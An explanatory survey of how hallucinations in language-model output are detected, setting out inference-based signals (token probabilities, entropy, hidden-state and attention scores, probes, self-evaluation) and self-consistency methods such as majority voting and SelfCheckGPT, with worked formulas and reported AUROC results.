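# Inference-based and self-consistency-based hallucination detection for language models

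## What does a hallucination detector do, and what are the two families?

A hallucination is language model output that is false or unsupported but reads as fact. A hallucination detector scores how likely a model's output is to be false. An answer's wording alone is a poor guide to whether it is true. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and that 40.2% of answers without a hedge were wrong. With a decent detector, a system can withhold its doubtful answers or pass them on for checking. Researchers can also use a detector to measure whether a change in the way a model reasons has made its answers more truthful. This is harder, because the change may affect the detector's signal as well as the answers.

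In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). It answered 3 July, but the correct date is in autumn. Someone who doesn't know the birthday and can't look it up could still come to doubt the answer in two ways. They could look at how the model produced it, since it may have given "3 July" hardly more probability than a dozen other dates. They could also ask again. Two more attempts gave 15 June and 1 January, and since a person has only one birthday, at least two of the three answers had to be false.

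Inference-based detection scores an output using signals from the single generation that produced it ("inference" here means running a trained model). Self-consistency-based detection scores an output by how much several generations for the same question agree. "Inference-based" is a working label, not an established category. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) sorts detectors into five classes, which include "self-consistency" but not "inference-based". Both families, as defined here, exclude methods that look up outside information, such as those that check an answer against retrieved documents.

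### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A token probability is the probability the model gave to a token it picked, given everything before it. The probability of the whole output is the product of its token probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.36.

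A low token probability is a fallible warning sign that a statement may be false. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates why with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text mentioned Messi many times is likely to put most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions, and whichever one the model generates may well be false.

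The model also needs a rule for picking the token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time and is deterministic. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which is how one model can produce three birthdays for one man. A setting called temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is. It divides every logit x before the conversion to probabilities:

p_i = exp(x_i / T) / Σ_j exp(x_j / T)

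Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, use the sentence "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates", with illustrative probabilities of 0.6 for "raise", 0.3 for "cut" and 0.1 for "hold". If those are the values at temperature T = 1, they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. Temperature only changes how widely decoding explores a distribution that the model has already computed, as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states explicitly.

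Temperature matters a good deal for self-consistency. A sample is one complete generation drawn at random from the model's output distribution. Near T = 0, ten samples will be almost identical whether or not the answer is true, so their agreement means little. At a very high temperature, even well-supported answers vary from sample to sample. Manakul and colleagues generated the answer under test at temperature 0 and compared it with 20 samples generated at temperature 1.

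Sampled answers can agree and still be wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it returned "2" or "3" in ten independent trials. The correct answer is 1, so any that agreed were wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one when asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib. Resampling reveals this inconsistency but doesn't show which answer is correct.

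To count agreement, a detector needs a rule for when two samples mean the same thing, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as strings. Many detectors use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. Farquhar and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. This two-way test is sometimes too strict. For example, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in another. The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the method counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer. NLI is a tool for comparing texts and, despite the shared word, has no special tie to inference-based detection.

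A language model turns incoming text into logits through a stack of layers. For each token, the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. The vector that leaves the last layer determines the next token's probabilities, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. Some inference-based detectors compute a statistic directly from the hidden states. Others use a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict falsehood from the hidden states. Both need access to the model's internals, and *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) points out that models available only through an online interface don't allow it. Sampling doesn't need this access, but it multiplies the computation required for generation.

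Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Like any other generated text, a trace has token probabilities and hidden states, and it varies from sample to sample. It can also be wrong when the answer is right. In an example from Pesaranghader and Li, a model correctly rejects a mortgage application but cites an income-to-loan ratio above 0.7 as the reason, when the real limit is 0.6. A detector that scores only the verdict would miss this error.

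### How researchers test a detector

Testing a detector requires a set of outputs with ground-truth labels, which are judgements of whether each output is true, made independently of the detector. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers take a dataset of questions with short reference answers, have a model answer the questions, and label each answer by comparing it with the reference, usually with an automatic method that also makes mistakes. The detector scores each answer without access to the reference, and the researchers check whether the false answers received higher scores than the true ones.

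The usual summary of that check is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector scores a random false answer above a random true one. Take five answers, two false and three true:

| Answer | Ground-truth label | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | false | 0.9 |
| B | true | 0.6 |
| C | false | 0.4 |
| D | true | 0.3 |
| E | true | 0.1 |

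Two false and three true answers make six pairs. A scores above B, D and E, which puts three pairs in the right order. C scores above D and E but below B, which adds two more. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank true answers as more suspicious than false ones. For example, hedging in *Wrong with Confidence* separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.56.

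Deciding which answers to reject requires a threshold, a score above which an answer counts as suspect, and AUROC does not provide one. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the table catches A, misses C and wrongly flags B. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches both false answers, A and C, but still flags B. Raising it to 0.7 avoids flagging B but misses C again. The AUROC is 0.83 in all three cases. The best threshold depends on how harmful a missed falsehood is compared with a false alarm.

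A single threshold may also fail to suit every subject. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) wrote correct and incorrect answers to numerical questions from a template, so the labels were certain, and ran them through Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. For the largest errors, one of their scores, which measures how strongly each token attends to itself, reached an AUROC of 0.86 on multiplication, 0.75 on dates in history and 0.65 on counting words. On all three subjects together it fell to 0.60. The typical score differs between subjects, so a true answer in one can look more suspicious than a false answer in another. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since each comes from the best-performing layer and template answers are a simpler case than text that a model generates itself.

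A detector is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are false. A detector can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every score in the table doesn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC is still 0.83, but the average score drops from 0.46 to 0.23 while 40% of the answers remain false.

The common measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. It sorts n predictions into bins B_m by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving each bin weight according to its size:

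ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

A bin with an average confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.75 (numbers from Pesaranghader and Li) has a gap of 0.17. Pesaranghader and Li recommend the measure for exposing models that are confidently wrong. It does that for a batch of answers with known labels, but it can't identify which individual answers are wrong. Better ranking doesn't guarantee better calibration in practice either. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found cases where adding worked examples to the prompt made a probe's classifications more accurate but its calibration worse.

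### False about the world or unfaithful to a source

"False" can mean at least two things here. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) distinguishes factuality, which is consistency with knowledge of the world, from source faithfulness, which is support from a text the model received. An answer can meet one criterion and fail the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025), a supplied passage dates the founding of Google to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is factually correct but unfaithful to the passage.

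The difference also affects how answers are labelled. Valjakka and colleagues formally define two criteria. An answer is a hallucination under reference faithfulness if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. It is a hallucination under factual correctness only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific claim that is untrue. The criteria agree on a correct answer with nothing added, a correct answer with a false detail added, and a wrong answer that contradicts the reference. They disagree when an answer adds true information that the reference does not support. For example, if the reference is only "Jane Austen" and the model correctly adds when Austen finished the manuscript, the answer is a hallucination only under reference faithfulness.

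A detector that works for one kind of error may miss the other. Hajji and colleagues tested several detectors on both. They labelled one dataset by hand and the rest with AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well an answer agrees with a reference. Semantic entropy, a self-consistency method that groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread, did best on questions that probed gaps in the model's knowledge. They also used passages that contradict themselves, so that no answer is justified. On these passages, semantic entropy scored an AUROC of 0.47 with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, slightly worse than guessing. They suggest that a contradictory passage leads the model to similar answers each time, so resampling produces no variation to detect. A score based on the model's attention to the supplied text reached 0.72.

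The 0.72 probably overstates the method's performance, because Hajji and colleagues tuned one of its settings on the same group of benchmarks. The result also doesn't extend to inference-based detection as a whole, since perplexity, which is computed from the token probabilities of a single generation, scored only 0.50 on the same passages.

Probes give mixed evidence on whether a detector trained on factual errors also catches unfaithful answers. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, had AUROCs above 0.87 on that dataset for all models with at least a billion parameters. On HaluEval, whose labels concern faithfulness to a supplied source, most of them fell to between 0.18 and 0.33, so far below 0.5 that they were ranking answers backwards. But Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain factual statements,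 using Llama-3.1-8B, and found that they also worked on questions about supplied passages and on news summaries. A detector tuned to factual errors can sometimes detect unfaithful answers, but its AUROC on factual errors is weak evidence of how well it will do so. More generally, Belikova and Rykov treat a score as a property of a detector and a benchmark together.

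## What do inference-based detectors read from a single generation?

Inference-based detectors differ mostly in how early a stage of the model's computation they read. Output probabilities are the easiest to get, since some online services return them. Hidden states are computed earlier, and reading them requires a copy of the model.

### Token probabilities

The probability of the whole output is a poor score because it is the product of the token probabilities and shrinks with every extra token. In an example from *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), the language model OPT-6.7b gave "Humans don't need water" a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and "H2O is water, which is essential for humans" about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶. The false sentence was roughly 400,000 times as probable, in large part because it is shorter.

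Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging. For an output of n tokens with probabilities p_1 to p_n:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ_i log p_i )

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the natural logarithms of those probabilities are −0.105, −0.223 and −1.609. Their mean is −0.646, so the perplexity is exp(0.646), or 1.91. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1. According to *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), the score relies on the assumption that unsupported answers are also less likely.

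Averaging can hide one doubtful name or date. Suppose the token with a probability of 0.2 is a year in a sentence of twenty tokens, and the seventeen new tokens have a probability of 0.95 each. Perplexity falls to 1.15. A sentence of twenty tokens at 0.85 each looks more suspicious, with a perplexity of 1.18, even though it has no especially doubtful word. Manakul and colleagues computed the maximum of −log p over a sentence as well as the average. The maximum avoids this problem because it depends only on the least probable token, and in this example it stays at 1.61 however long the sentence gets. However, one rare but correct word is then enough to flag a sentence.

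Perplexity uses only the tokens that the model picked. Entropy also takes in the ones it passed over. At a single position, with the sum running over every token w in the vocabulary:

H = −Σ_w p(w) log p(w)

Pesaranghader and Li get an entropy of about 0.90 for the Bank of Canada sentence, where the possible next words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If "raise" kept its 0.6 but forty other words shared the remaining 0.4 equally, the entropy would be 2.15. "Raise" would contribute the same amount to perplexity in both cases. Detectors usually average entropy over all positions, and some also divide by the logarithm of the vocabulary size so that the score lies between 0 and 1.

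*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) states the assumption that entropy is low when the training data support an answer well, because the context leaves only a few plausible next tokens. When support is weak, the distribution flattens and entropy rises. But entropy can also be high because a model has several ways to phrase one true answer, or low because the training text repeats a falsehood. Word frequency also affects the probabilities. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7b gave "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" about 400 times the probability of "Jennifer Aniston is a female person", although the sentences have the same number of words. They suggest that people rarely write down such an obvious fact.

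In practice the signal can be very weak. Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, in *LLM-Check*, scored passages in which human annotators had marked errors, and counted a passage as hallucinated if it contained any. With Llama-2-7B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.53 and average entropy 0.54. They also slid a window along the text and kept the entropy of its most uncertain stretch, so that the rest of the passage couldn't dilute a short false span. That reached 0.57. (The paper prints the same three figures for Llama-3-8B, which is probably a copying slip, but those for a third model, Vicuna-7B, are close.)

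The same scores reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79 on passages where another model had inserted errors. Here the detectors also had reference text in the prompt, which may account for some of the gain. Sriramanan and colleagues also point out that inserting errors can disturb the token probabilities, so a high AUROC on such data may partly reflect the editing.

Computing entropy also requires the whole distribution, which an interface may not return. *Chainpoll* (2023) used an interface that returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and the sampled token. Rescaling these probabilities to add up to one hides how much probability is missing. Five tokens at 0.2 each and five at 0.02 each both have an entropy of 1.61 after rescaling, although in the second case 90% of the probability lies on tokens that the interface didn't return. *Chainpoll* introduces a "pseudo-entropy" that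 keeps the original probabilities inside the logarithm, which gives 1.61 for the tokens at 0.2 and 3.91 for the tokens at 0.02.

### Hidden states and attention

A detector can recover a model's hidden states after the model has finished writing. It feeds the question and answer back in and records the states as the model processes them, which is called teacher forcing. A token's state depends only on the text up to that token, so the same model reproduces the states it had while writing, but a different model does not. When Sriramanan and colleagues had no access to the original model, they used an open substitute, so their scores measured how the substitute processed the text.

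Their method, LLM-Check, computes two scores from the internals without training anything. For the hidden score, the hidden states of the m tokens at one layer form the columns of a matrix H, with singular values σ_i:

hidden score = (1/m) log det(HᵀH) = (2/m) Σ_i log σ_i

The determinant grows with the volume that the token vectors span. Two vectors of length 1 at right angles have a determinant of 1 and a score of 0. At an angle of 30 degrees, the determinant is 0.25 and the score is −0.69. Yeats and colleagues explain that the method rests on the assumption that the vectors are more spread out when the text is a hallucination, so a high score suggests a hallucination.

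The attention score comes from the weights with which a layer mixes information between tokens. Every layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every token a set of weights over itself and the tokens before it, adding up to one. No token can attend to a later one, so the weights form a triangular matrix. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, and here those are the weights A_jj that each token places on itself. With n heads:

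attention score = (1/(m·n)) Σ_heads Σ_j log A_jj

If three tokens have self-weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 in a single head, their attention score is −1.00. On the annotated passages with Llama-2-7B, the attention score had an AUROC of 0.72, far better than any score from the token probabilities, and the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.58.

The attention score did not repeat its 0.72 on RAGTruth, a set of summaries with human-marked errors. Again computed with Llama-2-7B, it reached 0.54 on that model's own summaries and 0.58 on summaries by four other models. If the score reflected how a text was generated, it should have done better on Llama-2-7B's own summaries.

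It is unclear why a token's attention to itself should track truth, and studies disagree on whether high or low self-attention indicates hallucination. Sriramanan and colleagues and Yeats and colleagues found higher attention scores on hallucinations. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) instead treats weak self-attention as the warning sign, reasoning that strong self-attention shows a model building coherently on its previous inference. It also uses labelled validation data to choose the layer and the threshold. Performance in *LLM-Check* also varied widely between layers, so even a training-free score requires some labelled answers before it can be used.

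Yeats and colleagues tested the two scores on template answers about multiplication, history and counting. Both scores reliably detected replies that answered a different question, with AUROCs of 0.94 for the hidden score and 0.96 for the attention score. When replies repeated themselves with conflicting answers, both scores almost always ranked them in the wrong order, with AUROCs of 0.03 and 0.08. The hidden score probably fails here because repetition produces many nearly parallel token vectors, which shrinks the volume.

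Plain factual errors were much harder to detect across the three subjects, but Yeats and colleagues improved detection by comparing each answer with altered versions of it. They changed the number in the answer by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction, scored all six altered versions, and measured how many standard deviations the original score lay from their mean. For the smallest errors, this raised the AUROC of the hidden score from 0.56 to 0.96 and that of the attention score from 0.55 to 0.89. The model's internals evidently carry information about factual error, at least when the comparison is with almost identical text. However, the method requires six extra passes through the model, and plausible alternatives are easier to write for a number than for, say, the causes of a war.

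Later work uses more of the attention map. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) treats the map as a graph of connections between tokens and computes the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix. The eigenvalues differed between hallucinated and correct answers in more attention heads than the log-determinants did. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) includes among its baselines a version of the attention score that feeds the log-determinants into a trained classifier, or probe.

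### Probes

A probe replaces the fixed formula with one fitted to data. Researchers run a model on many statements or questions and save its hidden states. They label each statement or answer true or false, fit a classifier that predicts the label from the state, and choose the layer and token that work best on held-out examples. Probing assumes that the states contain information about truth that a small classifier can extract, and that this information takes the same form in new material.

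Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations) is an early example of these detectors. They argue that a model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true because its truth affects what comes next. For example, a text that says the sun orbits the Earth is likely to go on to call this an old misconception, while a text that says the Earth orbits the sun may move on to the other planets.

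Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 short statements on six topics, mostly from tables of facts, and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They then saved the language model's internal state at each statement's final token, from one of five layers, and trained a small neural network on five topics to classify statements on the sixth. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama-2-7B, where guessing gives about 50%. The same classifier reached only 54% with sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, so the wording alone revealed little about whether a statement was true. With Llama-2-7B, accuracy was 92% on cities and 69% on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the training text contains far more about cities.

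Results were weaker on text that the model wrote itself, which is the kind a hallucination detector has to judge. OPT-6.7b generated 245 factual statements, which three people checked. SAPLMA classified 64% of them correctly at the best layer, with an AUROC of 0.76. It classified about 70% of the statements as true, when about half were. After Azaria and Mitchell reset the threshold using 30% of the statements, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. The best layer also moved from the 20th to the 28th of 32, and they had no explanation for the change.

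Another weakness is reading only the final token, since the error may come much earlier. *HD-NDEs* (2025) tested probes on pairs of statements that differ by a word or two, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and its negation. When two sentences end alike, their last hidden states can be nearly identical. On such statements about companies, SAPLMA's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.68 across six models. *HD-NDEs* instead fits a differential equation to the path of the hidden states through the whole sentence. With Llama-2-7B, its best version reached an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.54 for SAPLMA.

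Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, trained their probe on a model's own answers from the start. The model answered each question once, and GPT-4o compared the answer with a reference. An answer counted as correct only if it had the same meaning and added nothing incorrect, conflicting or extra, so a true addition could count as an error. The detector is a small network, in the main experiments a transformer of 4 to 30 million parameters that reads the states of all the tokens at one layer. It outputs the probability p that the answer is correct, and training minimises the cross-entropy between p and the label y (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect):

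loss = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

*DRIFT* had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.94 across three models and four question sets. These figures use the best layer for each pairing of model and question set, which inflates them somewhat. When Bhatnagar and colleagues fixed the layer and tested the probe on question sets it hadn't trained on, most results with Qwen2.5-7B were still between 0.75 and 0.93. This is fairly strong transfer, though all four sets consist of questions with short, definite answers.

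The best layer was about the 20th of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and the 14th of 32 in Llama-2-7B. Bhatnagar and colleagues think the last layers discard information about confidence because choosing the next token doesn't require it. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) also favours the middle layers, based on probes trained at every layer. No single layer works for every model. *LUMOS* (2026), which still uses SAPLMA, tries each layer and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on held-out data.

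*DRIFT* can also run before the model has written anything, using only the hidden states of the question. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, this lowered the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.87. A system could use this early score to send a hard question straight to a stronger model. But because the score depends only on the question, it can't separate one answer from another, and would be the same whether the model answered "3 July" or "15 June".

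Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) described an earlier detector of this kind, P(IK), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. IK stands for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each question and trained a 52-billion-parameter model, with an added output, to predict the fraction that were correct. P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and it rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. P(IK) transferred unevenly to other tasks. After training on trivia alone, it had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but 0.61 on a story-completion task.

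Bhatnagar and colleagues say their probe detects cases where the model lacks the relevant knowledge and is uncertain, but not systematic errors from false training data or logical errors in reasoning. The labels mark an answer as wrong whatever the cause, so a high AUROC on factual questions mainly shows that uncertainty causes many of the errors there.

### Semantic entropy probes

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to predict semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among repeated samples, from the hidden state of one generation. They expected this to be easier than predicting agreement with an outside reference, because uncertainty is a property of the model itself.

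For each training question, Kossen and colleagues generated one answer by greedy decoding and saved a hidden state. They then drew ten samples at a temperature of 1 and computed their semantic entropy. A threshold γ split the questions into a high and a low group, chosen to make each group as uniform as possible:

γ* = argmin_γ [ Σ_low (H_j − mean_low)² + Σ_high (H_j − mean_high)² ]

Here H_j is the semantic entropy of question j, and each mean is taken over its group. A logistic regression then learned to predict the group from the hidden state. Training this probe does not require the right answers. Once trained, it reads one hidden state and requires no sampling.

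They tried two positions for the state, the last token of the question and that of the answer. With short answers, probes on the answer's last token separated high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, and probes on the question's last token did only slightly worse. Some of the highest figures are less impressive than they look because one of the datasets, BioASQ, contains many yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for different meanings. A probe could score well there just by recognising that kind of question.

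Another experiment gives better evidence that the probe tracks uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues trained a probe only on TriviaQA questions without passages, then tested it on questions with a passage containing the answer. Adding the passage raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9 without the passage, also fell.

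Semantic entropy probes detected false answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when both were tested on familiar tasks. On new tasks, they did better by 2 to 11 points of AUROC, depending on the model. One explanation from Kossen and colleagues is that a correctness probe may learn which subjects the model is bad at in the training set, and this doesn't transfer. Semantic entropy probes still performed worse than actual sampling. Like sampling, they must also miss falsehoods that the model repeats in every sample, since even a perfect probe would predict low entropy there.

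The recipe also works for other kinds of output if their meanings can be compared. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) applies it to code, grouping sampled programs by their behavior under symbolic execution and training probes at the same two positions.

A semantic entropy probe counts as inference-based because it reads only one generation, yet what it estimates is self-consistency.

### Self-evaluation

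In self-evaluation, the model judges whether an answer is correct. In P(True), the version by Kadavath and colleagues, the prompt contains the question, a proposed answer, and the options (A) True and (B) False. The score is the probability that the model gives to "(A)". With their largest model, answers that scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores bunched around 50% and were poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones.

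Performance on short answers improved further when the prompt also listed five of the model's own samples. This version of P(True) relies partly on self-consistency.

P(True) is a borderline case of inference-based detection. It judges a single output, but it needs a further query and uses the model's evaluation of the text rather than the process that generated it. The token probabilities of "3 July" come from generating the answer, while P(True) comes from a later computation on a prompt that presents "3 July" as a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues note that a model has no explicit way to distinguish its own tokens from a third party's. The judge can also be a different model. Azaria and Mitchell gave the 245 statements by OPT-6.7b to GPT-4, which classified 84.4% correctly without access to OPT's internals.

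Verbalised confidence is simpler still because the model just states a number. *OpenHalDet* (2026) sends the question and answer back to the same model, asks for a confidence c between 0 and 1, and uses 1 − c as the hallucination score. If it can't find a number in the reply, it sets c to 0.5. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra query by asking for the number together with the answer. On 100 TriviaQA questions, this gave AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for two models.

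Those figures are remarkable for a method that needs so little compute, but they rest on only nine wrong answers from one model and eight from the other. The confidence scores also depended on the wording of the request. When Meyer and colleagues rescored the same answers with equivalent prompts, the scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. With a threshold of 0.8, between 4% and 9% of the decisions changed.

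Smaller models do much worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The entropy of their output probabilities predicts correctness better. P(True) was also weak on the near-identical statements in *HD-NDEs*, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.57 for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

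The distinction between a model's opinion of its answer and the process that produced the answer is not sharp, because stated confidence may draw on that process. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a 2026 finding that models compute their confidence while answering, store it in hidden states near the answer, and retrieve it when asked. But it also cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the internal signals for calibration and for stated confidence lie in independent directions, so a probe and a direct question can disagree about the same answer. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, classify self-evaluation separately from perplexity and LLM-Check.

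### Access and cost

Almost all these methods take little computation to run once they are set up. Sriramanan and colleagues timed several of them with Llama-2-7B on one GPU. Entropy took 0.23 seconds per passage, the attention score took 0.22 seconds for all 32 layers, and a P(True) query took 0.17 seconds. The hidden score took 2.72 seconds because it requires a matrix decomposition at every layer. Bhatnagar and colleagues report that running *DRIFT* takes less than 0.1% of the computation for a single token. Probes take more work to set up because someone has to collect the training data.

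| Signal | Access needed | Labelled answers needed | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Probabilities of the picked tokens | To set a threshold | Almost none |
| Entropy | Full token distribution, or an approximation from the top few | To set a threshold | Almost none |
| Hidden and attention scores | Hidden states or attention weights | To choose a layer and a threshold | Matrix calculations; a second pass if the states were not saved |
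| Probe trained on correctness | Hidden states | Thousands, for training | One small classifier |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | None for training, but ten samples per training question | One small classifier |
| P(True) | Probability of the "True" option | A few worked examples help calibration | One short query |
| Verbalised confidence | Text only | To set a threshold | One short query, or a few more tokens |

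Detectors for a model behind an online service often have to rely on self-evaluation and whatever token probabilities the service returns. They can instead run the text through an open substitute model, but then the score no longer comes from the generation that produced the answer.

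## What do self-consistency detectors measure across repeated samples?

Most self-consistency detectors need only the text of a model's answers, so they also work on models available only through an online service. The name "self-consistency" comes from a method for improving answers, which researchers later adapted to measure a model's uncertainty.

### From majority vote to a test of doubt

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed replacing greedy decoding on reasoning problems with a method that samples many reasoning traces for one question and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. In one of their examples, the problem is to find how far Henry rode between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding,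 the language model PaLM-540B subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled traces reached the correct answer, 25, through different steps. With 40 samples per question, the method raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

The correct answer can win a vote without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can work even for a model that is right only 30% of the time, as long as its wrong answers are scattered. If fourteen wrong answers have a probability of 5% each, a vote over enough samples will almost certainly pick the right one. But if a single wrong answer has a probability of 40%, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick that answer.

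Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and they suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. By contrast, the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities, so weighting each vote by the average token probability of its sample produced 74.1% accuracy, about the same as equal votes.

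Voting requires answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers. Wang and colleagues thought the method could extend to open-ended text, given a good way to tell whether two answers agree or contradict each other. Self-consistency detectors differ mainly in how they judge this.

Self-consistency detectors assume that facts a model learned in training will recur from sample to sample, whereas if the model is inventing them, the samples will diverge and may contradict each other. Manakul and colleagues state this assumption for facts about a person or concept. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, trace the difference to how concentrated the model's probability is, much as in the earlier example of Messi and John Smith.

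Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give some evidence for the assumption that a model's sampled answers vary more in meaning when it is wrong. They drew ten answers per question from a 30-billion-parameter OPT model and counted the distinct meanings. An answer was considered correct if it shared enough of its wording with the reference. On TriviaQA, the average count was 1.89 for questions the model answered correctly and 3.89 for the rest. On CoQA, where the model receives a passage containing the answer, the averages were 1.27 and 1.77. When the count alone was used as a detector, its AUROC was 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA, so the assumption holds as a tendency with many exceptions.

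Farquhar and colleagues call the errors that fit the assumption "confabulations", meaning outputs that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. An error that the model repeats in every sample is not a confabulation.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT for long passages, in which some sentences may be true and others false. The model writes a passage and then 20 more samples from the same prompt. The detector compares each sentence of the original passage with the samples and gives it a score. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of making this comparison.

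Prompting is the most direct method. A language model reads each sample and judges whether it supports the sentence being checked. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. If 5 samples support a sentence, 14 don't and 1 produces an unclear reply, the average score is 14.5/20, or 0.725. This method requires many queries. With 20 samples, a passage of eight sentences takes 160.

The NLI version uses a smaller model trained to recognise entailment. The sample is the premise and the sentence is the hypothesis. From the model's logits for entailment, z_e, and contradiction, z_c, the detector computes

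P(contradict) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

and averages it over the samples. The formula ignores the neutral class, so even a sample that never mentions the fact in question affects the score. Suppose the logits are 5 for neutral, −1 for contradiction and −2 for entailment. The NLI model puts more than 99% of its probability on neutral, but P(contradict) is 0.73.

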